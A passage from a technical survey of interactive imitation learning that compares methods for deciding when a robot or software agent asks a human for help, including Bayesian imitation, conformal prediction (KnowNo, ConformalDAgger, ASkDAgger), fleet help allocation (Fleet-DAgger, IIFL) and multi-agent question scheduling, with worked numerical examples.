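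Computing the weights is a more immediate obstacle. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* calls the rule intractable and leaves finding a practical approximation as an open question. An ensemble is the obvious candidate, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse one where a catastrophe is possible, unless a strong argument shows that it covers all the relevant explanations of the data. In the forum discussion, Vanessa Kosoy suggested training several networks from different random starting points. Evan Hubinger objected that networks trained in the same way tend to behave alike, so they may all make the same mistake. The same objection applies to EnsembleDAgger and ThriftyDAgger, because disagreement within their ensembles can't trigger a request for help when the networks are all wrong in the same way.

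Finally, the demonstrator must be safe and always available, because the learner copies dangerous habits and may need help at any step, however late. The learner also decides afresh at each step whether to ask for help, with nothing like LazyDAgger's two thresholds to prevent rapid switching. Rapid switching matters little for someone who approves one email at a time, but it would make sharing control of a car very hard.

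### Asking when nothing similar has come up

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) describe a learner that asks for help when a situation is unlike earlier ones, which avoids the Bayesian calculation. They score each step by the chance of avoiding an irreparable mistake, and multiply the scores to get the chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run. The learner's regret is the demonstrator's overall chance minus its own.

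They begin with an impossibility result. If a learner's rate of asking falls to zero as runs get longer, its worst-case expected regret approaches 1, which means that the demonstrator is certain to avoid catastrophe and the learner is almost certain to cause one. This holds even if the learner knows all the situations in advance.

The proof divides the situations into many small sections, each with its own correct action, so the learner can't use an answer from one section to work out the correct action in another. Suppose there are 32,000 sections, a million steps and 1,000 questions. The learner has to guess in at least 31,000 sections and is wrong in about half of those. With the constants set to simple values, each wrong action carries an average risk of catastrophe of 1 in 128,000. But the learner takes about 484,000 wrong actions, so it has roughly a 2% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

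This does not contradict Cohen and colleagues' theorems. With 32,000 independent sections and two actions, there are 2³²⁰⁰⁰ possible demonstrators. If they all start with equal weight, w is so small that the Bayesian limit on queries is useless.

The exception covers demonstrators who follow simpler rules. The learner must know a class of policies that includes the demonstrator's, and the class must not be flexible enough to fit every pattern of answers. Littlestone dimension and VC dimension both measure this flexibility. The class needs either a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension together with situations that are not too concentrated on particular points. For example, the class of rules "brake when the gap is shorter than some fixed distance" has a finite VC dimension, because that one distance determines the answer in every situation.

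Under these conditions, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret and rate of asking both go to zero. A standard learning method proposes an action, and the algorithm finds the most similar situation in which the demonstrator, when asked, chose that action. If that situation is too different from the current one, the algorithm asks the demonstrator. It also occasionally asks at random to keep learning. Unlike ThriftyDAgger's novelty signal, this test depends on the proposed action. For example, a learner driving on a familiar road would still ask before overtaking if the demonstrator had never overtaken anywhere similar.

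The algorithm relies on local generalization, the assumption that an action the demonstrator chose in one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. Whether that is true depends on how the system measures similarity, and plain distance would be a poor measure for a task like peg insertion.

The learner also becomes self-sufficient slowly. If n numbers describe a situation, the limit on questions over T steps grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). Kelly and colleagues' driving learner received seven numbers, which would put the limit at about 630,000 questions in a million steps, before counting constants that could make it larger. Like Cohen and colleagues, Plaut and colleagues measure the learner against its demonstrator, and they suggest avoiding high-stakes applications where no demonstrator is almost always safe.

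A learner can avoid catastrophe and still perform poorly. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend the guarantee to ordinary reward. In their motivating problem, one untried action leads to high reward forever and another leads to low reward forever. Trial and error can't help because the learner can't undo its first choice. They prove, under much the same assumptions as before, that if the learner can ask a demonstrator for help, its average reward approaches the demonstrator's while its rate of asking still falls to zero.

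### Counting labels one at a time

These results don't show whether a question is more useful than an ordinary demonstration. Foster and colleagues found that interaction cannot improve on cloning without further assumptions, but they measured the demonstrator's work in whole demonstrations. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count individual labelled states instead and prove that interaction can then do better than cloning.

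Their algorithm, Stagger, lets the learner complete a run, picks one state from it at random and asks the demonstrator what to do there. It then updates the learner and starts another run. After N labels, the gap between the demonstrator's performance and the learner's is at most about

uT log(B) / N,

where T is the length of a run, B is the number of policies the learner could represent, and u is the cost of recovering from one mistake, as in DAgger's bound. Suppose an interactive label costs C times as much as a recorded one. For the same money, the bound for cloning is about RT log(B) / (CN), where R is the highest total reward in a run. Stagger therefore has the better guarantee when C is well below R/u.

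If R is 1,000 and u is 5, an interactive label is worth buying if it costs well under 200 times as much as a recorded one. If a single mistake can ruin the whole run, u is close to R and the advantage disappears. Stagger also interrupts the demonstrator for every label, so C must include the cost of the interruption.

Li and Zhang tested Stagger on four simulated robots, with trained networks as demonstrators. On several, it matched or beat cloning with half as many labels, although the gains were smaller on the easier tasks. The proof assumes a finite set of actions and a deterministic demonstrator that the learner can represent exactly. The robots' actions were continuous, so the experiments support the idea but don't test the theorem.

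The Warm-Stagger variant starts from recorded demonstrations and then asks questions. Li and Zhang use an imaginary path along a cliff edge to show why this combination can help. The demonstrator mostly stays on the edge and sometimes slips onto a safe slope. A learner that makes a mistake on the slope ends up in a rest area. The demonstrator never goes there, so cloning never learns how to leave it, while Stagger keeps falling off the cliff before it has learned the edge. Warm-Stagger learns the edge from the recordings and needs only a few questions about the rest area. In a simulation, it clearly beat both methods for the same number of labels when it started with 800 recorded ones. When it started with only 200, it still had to learn much of the edge by falling.

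Li and Zhang assign no penalty to running the learner, so when it falls from the cliff they count only the label that follows. That is reasonable in a simulator, but it makes Stagger unsuitable for training a learner on real clients, who may leave after one bad email.

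## KnowNo and ConformalDAgger, which calibrate the threshold for asking

The Bayesian imitator's guarantees hold only if its list of models includes the demonstrator. Conformal prediction needs no model of the demonstrator. It uses past cases with known answers to set the threshold for asking, so that the options a learner keeps include the right one in, say, 90% of new cases. KnowNo applies this method to robots that plan with a language model, and ConformalDAgger adapts it to interactive imitation learning.

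### Conformal prediction with 19 cases

Suppose a language model plans for a kitchen robot. For each instruction, it gives a probability to every option on a short list. The designers want the right option to stay on the list in at least 90% of new cases, which means an error rate ε of 10%. They collect N = 19 past instructions for which they know the right option, called the calibration set, and take three steps:

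1. **Score the past cases.** The score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right option. If the model gave it 0.9, the score is 0.1. If the model gave it only 0.2, the score is 0.8.
2. **Take a quantile.** The designers sort the scores and pick the one in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. Here 20 × 0.9 = 18, so they pick the 18th smallest. Say it is 0.75.
3. **Keep every option that passes.** In a new case, an option stays if 1 minus its probability is at most 0.75, so its probability must be 0.25 or more.

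For a new instruction, the robot has four options with probabilities of 0.55, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05. Two of them meet the threshold, so the robot asks the person to choose. If the probabilities were 0.80, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04, only one option would meet the threshold and the robot would act on it.

The 90% comes from ranking the new case's score among the 19 old ones. If the new case comes from the same source as the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places. The right option passes if the score takes one of the lowest 18 places, which happens with probability 18/20. The 90% holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. A poor model gives low probabilities to right options, which lowers the probability an option needs to pass, so the robot keeps more options and asks more often.

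### KnowNo

In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) built KnowNo on this procedure. The language model first writes four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and KnowNo records the probability of each letter. Comparing letters avoids a bias against long sentences, which get lower probabilities because they contain more words.

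If exactly one option passes, the robot carries it out. Otherwise the person picks from the options that passed, or stops the robot if the right one is missing. If the person chooses correctly, the plan can fail only when the right option did not pass.

In a task with several steps, each action changes what the robot sees next, so the steps are not independent samples. KnowNo therefore calibrates on whole tasks and gives each task the score of its worst step. If the model gave the right option probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 over three steps, the task scores 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. The guarantee covers all the steps of a task together. Longer tasks have more chances of a bad step, so they tend to lower the threshold probability and make the robot ask more often throughout.

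The main tests used PaLM 2, a Google language model. In simulation, the robot received vague instructions, such as to move "a few blocks". Of the methods tested, KnowNo's success rate stayed closest to the 85% target. On real robots, Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with Simple Set, which adds options in order of probability until their combined probability reaches a chosen level. They tuned that level in simulation so that both methods would plan equally well.

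| Task | Method | Right plan | Task completed | Steps with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food, target 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% |
| | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% |
| | Never asking | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen errands, target 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| | Never asking | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo asked for help less often than Simple Set for equally good plans, but it still asked at least once in 92% of the food-sorting trials. Many of the instructions were deliberately ambiguous, and language models have improved greatly since 2023, so these rates are now mainly of historical interest.

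A more lasting problem is that the guarantee covers only the choice of plan, and the robot could not always carry the plan out. In the kitchen, it had the right plan in 87% of trials but completed the task in only 76%.

Another test, without a robot, used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that tended to choose the letters D and E over A and B. KnowNo still reached its 85% target, but it asked for help in 86% of cases instead of 67%.

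### Fewer questions, and cheaper ones

In *CoFineLLM*, Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) reduce the number of questions by accounting for the conformal threshold when they train the planner. They penalize the planner when a wrong option passes the threshold along with the right one. They tested the method on a small language model that directs an agent around a grid, with six possible actions and a target of 95%.

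Before any training, all six actions passed at every step, so the agent always asked. After ordinary training on the right actions, it asked at 12.7% of steps, and with the penalty it asked at 9.7%. Ordinary training therefore accounts for nearly all of the reduction, but the penalty also raised the share of missions that the agent planned without asking any questions from 41% to 50%.

Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, object that KnowNo assumes the robot can carry out whatever plan it chooses. Their robot samples ten possible movements and predicts the outcome of each with a learned simulator. A vision-language model, which handles both images and text, describes the outcomes in words and then judges which description fits the instruction. It can also answer "none of the above". The conformal filter leads to one of three responses:

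- If one movement passes, the robot carries it out.
- If several options pass, the robot asks a question in words, such as which bin the person means.
- If only "none of the above" passes, the robot asks the person to take the controls, and later trains on the correction.

The vision-language model was overconfident at first. When told to put a block in the hole on the user's "dominant-hand side", it tended to accept the right-hand hole if all ten movements led there. Yuan and colleagues therefore have it list what the user might mean before it judges the movements. If the list includes the possibility that the user is left-handed, "none of the above" becomes a plausible answer.

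They measured the share of each run that the person spent controlling the robot. When the robot placed a cup in a bin, the share was 6%, compared with 10% under HG-DAgger and 16% under EnsembleDAgger. When it inserted a block into a hole, the shares were 5%, 6% and 26%. They counted each question as one step of control and made no allowance for latency. Including latency could reverse the one-point lead over HG-DAgger on the insertion task, although HG-DAgger's figure leaves out the time the person spent watching the robot.

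After training on the corrections, the robot succeeded in 85% of the cup trials, exactly the target. Its success rate was somewhat below target on the insertion task and in simulation, where the learned simulator had trouble predicting precise contact. The guarantee assumes that the predicted outcomes and their descriptions are correct.

### What the 90% leaves out

The 90% in the kitchen example is an average over both new cases and possible calibration sets, but a designer has only one calibration set. By the formula that Ren and colleagues use, about four in ten sets of 19 cases would give a long-run rate below 90%, and one in a hundred would give less than about 70%. With 400 cases, the number they used, one set in a hundred would give less than about 86%. KnowNo uses a target error rate slightly lower than the user requested, so that 99% of calibration sets would meet the request. Labelling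 400 multi-step examples took about four hours.

The rate is also an average over kinds of task. If four-fifths of cases are easy, a robot that keeps the right option in all of those and in half of the hard ones still reaches 90%. The rate includes cases where the robot asks for help, so the robot can be wrong more than 10% of the time when it acts without asking. If it asks in half of all cases and every error falls in the other half, one in five of its unassisted actions is wrong.

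All errors also count equally toward the 10% limit, whether the robot puts a metal bowl in the microwave or fetches the wrong drink. A designer who is worried about one dangerous step needs a separate rule for it.

The counting argument fails if new cases come from a different source than the calibration cases. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, explain that the standard method often keeps too few options when the topics change. They give more weight to the calibration cases that most resemble the new prompts, as measured by how hard it is for a classifier to tell them apart. This requires a batch of new prompts but not their answers. On multiple-choice exam questions, their method kept the right answer more reliably than the standard one, especially when the topics differed greatly.

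A threshold can still meet its target after the task mix changes. Wang and colleagues kept their old threshold for missions with new objects, and the agent planned 98% of them correctly with help, above the 95% target. But the new grid had 15 squares instead of 36, and the agent asked for less help there. The new missions were probably easier, which makes this a weak test.

The guarantee can also fail when the tasks stay the same and only the model's settings change. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) tested eight small language models on multiple-choice questions, with a target of having the right answer pass the threshold 90% of the time. The models ran at a temperature of 0.5, with their weights compressed to four bits. When the calibration used the same settings, the right answer passed 90.2% of the time.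 When it used other temperatures or levels of compression, the average fell to 63.9%, and the worst result was 50.8%.

Temperature controls how much of the probability goes to a model's top option. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. In the kitchen example, 0.55 and 0.30 become about 0.75 and 0.22. The threshold is still 0.25, so only one option passes and the robot acts without asking, although neither the instruction nor the model has changed.

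The effect varied across models and datasets, and some mismatches made the method keep too many options instead of too few. As a cautious remedy, Doula and Mühlhäuser calibrate separately for every setting the model might run under, then use the threshold that keeps the most options. A robot that followed this rule would be safe under all of those settings but would ask more often.

### ConformalDAgger, for a demonstrator who changes

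Reweighting old cases cannot help if the right answer has changed, for example because the demonstrator now does the task differently. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2025) presents ConformalDAgger, which is designed for this situation. The method updates its uncertainty estimate during the task, each time the demonstrator provides an action.

The method places an interval around the learner's proposed action, with a margin q on either side. The interval should contain the demonstrator's action in a chosen share of steps, such as 90%. When the demonstrator's action arrives, the margin changes to

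q + (γ/p)(err − α),

where α is the allowed error rate, here 0.1, and err is 1 if the demonstrator's action fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside. The step size γ controls how fast the margin moves, and p is the probability that a label would arrive at that step. If no label arrives, the margin stays the same.

If γ is 0.01 and a label arrives at every step (p = 1), a miss widens the margin by 0.009 and a hit narrows it by 0.001, so the two balance out when one step in ten is a miss. If a label arrives at only one step in five, dividing by p = 0.2 makes each adjustment five times as large, so a miss widens the margin by 0.045 and a hit narrows it by 0.005. On average, the margin then moves as it would if every label had arrived.

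The robot receives labels when it asks for them or when the demonstrator steps in unprompted. It asks when the interval is wider than a threshold, which Zhao and colleagues chose by hand so that the robot would ask little at first. The conformal update therefore calibrates the width of the interval but not the threshold.

The method also depends on labels that the robot did not request. If the robot is confident and nobody intervenes, the margin never changes, and the robot cannot detect that the demonstrator now wants something else. In the main experiments, the demonstrator therefore gave unrequested labels at random on 20% of steps.

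In the simulated test, a robot carried a cup to a goal over 15 rounds, and the demonstrator switched to a different goal in the fifth. Under ConformalDAgger, the demonstrator's share of the steps then rose from about 20% to about 60%, compared with about 30% under EnsembleDAgger. ConformalDAgger's interval missed the demonstrator's action in up to 40% of steps at the switch, before settling at about 20%. An interval based on EnsembleDAgger's variance missed it in 100% of steps at the switch and 40% later. ConformalDAgger's learner also matched the new behaviour more closely after retraining.

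The two methods did about equally well when the demonstrator kept the same goal or when only the robot's starting position changed, so ConformalDAgger has an advantage only when the demonstrator's goal changes. An ensemble measures how unfamiliar the scene is, and a table it was trained on doesn't become less familiar when the person decides to put the cup somewhere else.

Zhao and colleagues then had a real robot arm wipe a marker line off a whiteboard. A person gave 50 demonstrations with a straight stroke and later switched to a zigzag. ConformalDAgger asked for far more help after the switch than when the person kept to the straight stroke, while EnsembleDAgger and SafeDAgger asked for only slightly more. LazyDAgger asked at similar points in the task but not in every run, so it gathered too little data on the new stroke. After retraining, ConformalDAgger's robot made a more distinct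 zigzag than EnsembleDAgger's or SafeDAgger's, but the researchers judged this by eye.

ConformalDAgger's guarantee holds even when the demonstrator changes, but it applies to the average error rate over a very long run, so the interval could miss for a long stretch and make up for it later. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that real robot runs are finite. They also reset the margin at the start of each episode, and an episode of the simulated task lasted at most 100 steps.

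### ASkDAgger, where the person approves a plan

When ConformalDAgger asks for help, the person demonstrates the right action without knowing what the robot was about to do. In *ASKDAGGER* (Luijkx, Ajanovic et al., 2025), the learner first shows its planned action, for example by marking on a camera image where it will pick up an object and where it will put it down. The person then approves the plan or demonstrates a better one. This works when decisions come every few seconds or minutes, but not for steering a car, where they come too fast to review.

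An approval or rejection shows whether the learner would have succeeded, and ASkDAgger uses this to set its threshold for asking. The user chooses a target, such as the share of the learner's failures that should trigger a request, known as the sensitivity. The user can instead set a minimum success rate for learner and person together, or limit how often the learner asks about plans that were fine. For a sensitivity target, the algorithm works as follows:

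1. **Collect recent answers.** It pairs each approval or rejection with the learner's uncertainty at the time. Uncertainty tends to fall as training goes on, so the algorithm adjusts the older values to match the current level.
2. **Fit a curve.** The curve gives the chance of failure at each level of uncertainty.
3. **Fill the gaps.** For steps where the learner did not ask, the algorithm draws a guessed outcome from the curve.
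4. **Set the threshold.** It picks the level of uncertainty that has the target share of failures above it. It repeats the guessing many times and takes the median threshold.

The learner also asks at random, on 20% of steps in the robot experiments, because it would otherwise get answers only about plans it was unsure of. These random requests catch a fifth of the failures that the threshold misses, so the threshold has to catch only 87.5% of failures to reach an overall sensitivity of 90%.

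Luijkx and colleagues tested the threshold on a program learning to recognise handwritten digits. A target of 90% produced a sensitivity of 89.9%, and a target of 50% produced 49.7%. Without the guessed outcomes, the 90% target produced only 62.8%. The full method matches its targets impressively well, but it has no proof like KnowNo's, and its accuracy depends on how well the curve fits. Even at a sensitivity of exactly 90%, the learner acts without asking in one out of ten cases where it will fail.

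The algorithm adds approved plans to the training data as if the person had demonstrated them. The person can also relabel a rejected plan with an instruction that it fits. For example, if the robot was told to pack the red block but reached for the blue one, the person can relabel the plan as the right response to "pack the blue block". In retraining, the algorithm gives priority to recent cases in which the learner was confident and wrong.

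On four simulated packing and sorting tasks, ASkDAgger's learner did at least as well as SafeDAgger's and ThriftyDAgger's after 300 demonstrations, and people would have had to provide far fewer of those demonstrations from scratch. It did better on commands about objects never named in the training commands, because some relabelled mistakes involved those objects. The version of ThriftyDAgger in this comparison estimated risk from the learner's own output instead of using a separately trained risk network. A program decided whether to approve each plan by running it in the simulator and checking the result.

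A person gave the approvals when a real robot arm inserted bolts into a model engine. Approvals nearly halved the person's average response time, from 7.0 seconds for a demonstration to 3.7. They hardly sped up the training, because the robot needed about 25 seconds to carry out either one. The full cycle took 37 seconds with an approval and 40 with a demonstration.

The saving also depends on how carefully the person has to check each plan. When Luijkx and colleagues counted an approval as the same amount of effort as a demonstration, ASkDAgger's advantage remained only for the unfamiliar objects. They did not measure mental effort, and they assumed the person judges every plan correctly. A hasty approval of a bad plan would teach the learner the wrong action. It would also count as evidence that the learner is reliable at that level of uncertainty, which could raise the threshold and let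 similar mistakes through without a request.

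## Many agents sharing few people

A gate such as ThriftyDAgger's determines whether one learner needs help, on the assumption that someone is free to give it. When learners outnumber people, several may need help at once, so another rule is needed for which learner gets it first. In the card-game study with three robots, the requests queued. Companies face the same problem on a larger scale. According to Robohub's *Interactive fleet learning* (2023), Waymo, Zoox and Amazon fall back on remote staff, but robotics companies have had to use ad hoc methods to decide when a robot should cede control.

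### Fleet-DAgger

Hoque and colleagues define the fleet problem formally in *Fleet-DAgger*. N robots do the same task in separate workspaces, all running the same learner, and M people, far fewer than N, can help them. Each person helps one robot at a time, either by taking the controls or by physically rescuing a robot that cannot continue, such as one that has fallen over (a "hard reset"). The learner trains on every action people take at the controls, so helping one robot benefits all of them.

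An allocation rule decides at each step who helps which robot. The measure of its quality is the return on human effort:

return on human effort = E[(total reward of all robots) / (total steps of human help)].

Suppose each completed task earns a reward of 1, the fleet completes 800 tasks, and people spend 50,000 steps helping. The return is 0.016 per step of help, or 1.6 per hundred steps.

LazyDAgger's supervisor burden measures only the human effort that help requires, whereas this ratio also includes what the fleet achieves. But it leaves out latency, because Hoque and colleagues assume that people can move between robots instantly and understand each new situation perfectly. The ratio can also be high for a fleet that rarely asks for help and gets little done. In one simulated task, a version of their method that considered only uncertainty had a much higher ratio than the others early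 on, but completed very few tasks.

Fleet-DAgger assigns people with a priority function, which gives each robot a score of zero or more based on its state and the current learner. At every step, the rule works as follows:

1. **Let people finish.** Someone who has taken the controls keeps them for a minimum number of steps, and someone performing a reset completes it.
2. **Keep helping if necessary.** After the minimum time, the person stays with the robot if its priority is still high.
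3. **Assign whoever is free.** Free people go to the robots with the highest scores that nobody is helping.
4. **Ignore scores of zero.** These robots get no help, even if someone is free.

The minimum time prevents rapid switching, much as LazyDAgger's two thresholds do. In simulation, a minimum of five steps gave a better return than a minimum of one step or of 20 or more steps. The one-step minimum ended help too early, and the longer ones prolonged it needlessly.

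A gate designed for one robot, such as EnsembleDAgger's ensemble variance, can supply the score for ranking robots. Hoque and colleagues propose a priority function called C.U.R., for constraint, uncertainty and risk. It puts robots that need a reset first, then those with high uncertainty, then those likely to fail soon. During an initial period, however, it leaves fallen robots where they are, because the half-trained learner would probably fall again and people's time is better spent teaching it.

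### A hundred robots, then four

The main simulation ran for 10,000 steps with 100 robots and ten supervisors, which were trained programs. The tasks were walking on two legs, walking on four legs and manipulating a cube with a robot hand. C.U.R. had the most completions and the highest return on human effort in all three tasks.

The paper's abstract reports a return up to 8.8 times that of the baselines, without naming the task. The 8.8 figure probably comes from one of the simulated walking tasks, since C.U.R.'s lead was smaller with the robot hand and on physical robots. It is also a maximum over several baselines, so it is not the typical advantage over another sensible rule.

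Hoque and colleagues then ran the trained learners for another 10,000 steps, with resets but no human control. The table gives the number of successes.

| How the fleet had allocated help | Two legs | Four legs | Robot hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resets only | 0 | 33 | 70 |
| At random | 746 | 207 | 7,360 |
| By ensemble variance | 618 | 257 | 3,032 |
| By novelty and risk, as in ThriftyDAgger | – | – | 4,296 |
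| By C.U.R. | 771 | 257 | 6,033 |
| Demonstrator in control throughout | 894 | 293 | 21,609 |

Random allocation used about as much human time as C.U.R. and trained a learner that was nearly as good on the two-legged task and better on the hand task. C.U.R.'s advantage during training therefore seems to come more from getting robots out of trouble than from choosing the most instructive moments for a demonstration.

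With one person for 100 robots, the robots fell faster than that person could reset them. The robots completed more walking tasks when there were more people, but the return on human effort was highest with ten people, and the robots completed only slightly more tasks with 50 people than with 25.

In the physical test, four robot arms pushed cubes to target positions while two people helped over the internet. The arms were in two laboratories about a kilometre apart, and the people were at a third site, according to Robohub. C.U.R. again did best on every measure, but only by a small margin. Hoque and colleagues suggest this was partly because risk was harder to estimate from camera images.

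### Two people with different habits

Fleet-DAgger assumes that all the people act alike. If they have different habits, ensemble variance will be high in even more places where the robot needs no help. *IIFL* (Datta, Hoque and colleagues, 2023) drops this assumption. Its learner gives every possible action a score, called an energy, which is lower for more likely actions. It can therefore represent two good routes around an obstacle at once, whereas an ordinary network may average them and steer into the obstacle.

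To measure uncertainty, they train two such models and compare the probabilities that each assigns to the actions, as Cohen and colleagues do with their Bayesian candidates. The measure is the Jeffreys divergence,

D = Σ (p₁(a) − p₂(a)) ln(p₁(a) / p₂(a)),

where the sum runs over the actions and becomes an integral when they are continuous. If both models give each of two routes a probability of 0.5, D is 0 and the robot has no reason to ask. If one model gives them 0.9 and 0.1 and the other gives 0.1 and 0.9, D is about 3.5.

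Datta and colleagues repeated the test with four arms and two people, adding an obstacle in the middle of each workspace. When both routes around the obstacle were equally long, one person pushed the cube clockwise and the other anticlockwise. The new method averaged 36 successes per trial, compared with 7 for the earlier fleet method with ensemble variance. Its return on human effort was 0.71, compared with 0.13. Much of the gain came from the learner itself, since an energy-based learner that received resets but no takeovers averaged 20 successes, while an ordinary cloned learner averaged 2.

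A simulated cube-stacking task gives better evidence for the uncertainty measure. The supervisors used four different grasps. The robots stacked about 27 cubes when the fleet used the divergence to assign help, and none when it assigned help at random. The drawback is that the divergence took 340 times as long to compute as ensemble variance.

### Searching, asking and carrying on

A robot waiting for help has little useful to do. If it has fallen, it lies idle until someone resets it, and if it is only uncertain, Fleet-DAgger lets it continue with the policy it is uncertain about. A software agent can often do other work while it waits. For example, an agent building a daily sales report may not know which time zone defines a business day, but it can still write the code that formats the tables. It might also find the answer in an old report without asking anyone.

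*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models this situation with one person and several agents, each with its own task. Every task lacks one requirement but includes some independent work that can proceed without it. In each period, an agent can either search the records for the requirement or do one unit of independent work. It can also send the person a question, which stays pending while the agent continues to work or search. If a search succeeds before the person answers, the agent withdraws the question.

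The person is available in each period with probability a and answers at most one question. There are four costs:

- **Delay**, w for each period in which the task is unfinished.
- **Searching**, c for each attempt.
- **Notifying the person**, κ for each question, even if the agent later withdraws it.
- **Answering**, η for each answer the person gives.

The last two correspond roughly to the parts of LazyDAgger's burden, with κ for the interruption and η for the time spent helping.

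Let p be the probability that the records contain the requirement, and α the probability that one search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

q(k) = pα(1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p(1 − α)^k).

The numerator is the chance that the requirement is there, that k searches miss it and that the next finds it. The denominator is the chance of k failures for either reason. With p = 0.6 and α = 0.5:

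- q(0) = 0.30 / 1 = 0.30
- q(1) = 0.15 / 0.70 ≈ 0.21
- q(2) = 0.075 / 0.55 ≈ 0.14

Each failure makes it more likely that the records never contained the requirement, so searching becomes less worthwhile.

### When to stop searching

Consider a single agent that has finished its independent work. Wang and colleagues prove that it needs only two thresholds on the number of failed searches: one for when to ask, and one for when to stop searching with a question already pending. If the person is unavailable in the current period, the agent with a pending question should search again only if

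q(k)(η + w/a) > c.

A successful search spares a person from answering and spares the agent an average wait of 1/a periods. With w = η = 1, a = 0.5 and c = 0.1, the total saving is 1 + 2 = 3, so another search is worthwhile while its chance of success is above 0.1/3, or about 0.033. With the p and α of the earlier example, the chance is 0.043 after four failures and 0.022 after five, so the agent stops searching after the fifth.

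The threshold for asking depends on κ. In the same example, the agent asks at once if κ is 1.5 and keeps searching while it waits. It asks after one failure if κ is 3, after three if κ is 8, and after six if κ is 60. When κ is 60, the agent searches longer before asking than it would if a question were already pending, because finding the answer itself would still avoid the interruption.

### Why more work can mean asking earlier

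It might seem that an agent with plenty of other work can afford to put off its question. But searching takes up a period that the agent could have spent on that work, whereas the person can answer while the agent works. Suppose a search always finds the requirement if it is there, p = 0.5, a = 0.5, c = 0.1, and the other three costs are 1. These are the expected total costs:

| Independent work left | Search first | Ask first |
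|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One unit | 3.60 | 3.55 |

An agent with no other work should search, and an agent with a unit of other work should ask. If the person is unavailable, the second agent searches anyway. The probability that the person must answer is 50% for the first agent and 75% for the second.

If the agent had to stop searching once it asked, asking first would cost 4.00 with one unit of work, and the agent would do better to search first. An interface that lets agents keep searching after they ask, and withdraw the question later, can therefore lead to more questions and a lower total cost.

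Wang and colleagues found similar effects when a search could miss an existing requirement. One more unit of work raised the expected number of human answers in at least 88% of the settings tested. Withdrawal lowered the cost in every setting, but also raised the number of answers in 19% to 40% of them. The number of questions an agent asks is therefore a poor measure of how well it uses a person's time.

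### Why no separate score is enough

With several agents, someone must also choose which question the person answers first. Wang and colleagues prove that picking the task with the highest score is not always optimal, however the score is calculated from the task's urgency and its chance of a successful search. Their counterexample has three tasks, the person is always available, and one search is enough to tell whether the records hold the requirement.

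Task A is urgent, with a delay cost of 4 per period, and a search would succeed 75% of the time. Task B has a delay cost of 1, and a search would succeed 10% of the time. Task C has a delay cost of 0.5, and a search would never succeed, so only the person can supply its requirement. The table gives the total expected cost for each choice of which task the person answers first.

| Tasks waiting | Answer A first | Answer B first | Answer C first |
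|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 | – |
| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 | 7.860 |

With only A and B, the person should answer A's urgent question first, since delaying B does little harm. When C joins, answering A first would probably leave both B and C needing the person. It is better to answer B while A searches, because A will probably find its own answer and leave the person free for C. A score computed from each task alone can't produce both orders, because A and B are the same in both cases.

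Fleet-DAgger's priority function is a score of this kind, since it rates each robot separately. The proof does not apply to it directly, because robots in a fleet cannot look up what they need. Even among agents that can, the problem rarely matters. In about 3,900 random sets of three tasks, adding the third task reversed the order of the other two in 2% of cases and changed the best first answer in 0.8%.

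### The Pairwise Coordination Policy

An exact solution has to consider every combination of the tasks' states, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of tasks. The Pairwise Coordination Policy (PCP) instead solves exactly only for single tasks and pairs. Let V_i be the lowest expected cost of task i if it had a person to itself, and V_ij the lowest expected cost of tasks i and j if they shared one. The price of sharing is

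Δ_ij = V_ij − V_i − V_j,

and the estimated cost of the whole set is the sum of all the V_i plus the sum of all the Δ_ij. In each period, PCP chooses the combination of questions, searches and work that minimizes the immediate cost plus the estimated cost of what remains.

Suppose three agents have finished everything else, no search can help, and their penalties per period of delay are 4, 2 and 1. The person is available half the time, so each answer takes two periods on average. In each pair, the less urgent task waits two extra periods, so the three pairs add penalties of 4, 2 and 2, or 8 in total. If the person answers in order of urgency, the second task waits two extra periods at 2 each and the third waits four at 1 each. This also totals 8, so the pairwise estimate is exact in this case.

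It is also exact when at most two requirements are missing. When searches can no longer succeed but agents still have work to do, PCP costs at most twice the optimum. Wang and colleagues have no comparable guarantee for the general case with useful searches and leave finding one as an open problem.

They tested PCP on 864 synthetic sets of three or four tasks, small enough for them to compute the optimum. The table includes a version that plans each task well but ignores the effects of sharing.

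| Policy | Mean cost above optimum | Largest | Average saving with PCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCP | 0.07% | 1.9% | – |
| PCP without the price of sharing | 1.24% | 21% | 1% |
| Always ask, most urgent first | 31% | 236% | 18% |
| Search once when blocked, then ask | 43% | 138% | 29% |
| Always ask, in random order | 59% | 331% | 31% |

The savings of 18% to 31% are relative to crude rules, two of which never search. Most of the improvement comes from balancing searching, working and asking within each task. Accounting for other tasks' need for the person adds only about 1%, but this matters more as more tasks compete. In simulations, it saved 2.3% with four tasks and 12.1% with 48.

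A successful search also helps the other agents because it frees the person to help them. When searching was expensive and there were four tasks with no independent work, the version without the price averaged 1.5 searches per set, while PCP and the optimal policy both averaged 2.7.

### Four purchases and a scripted manager

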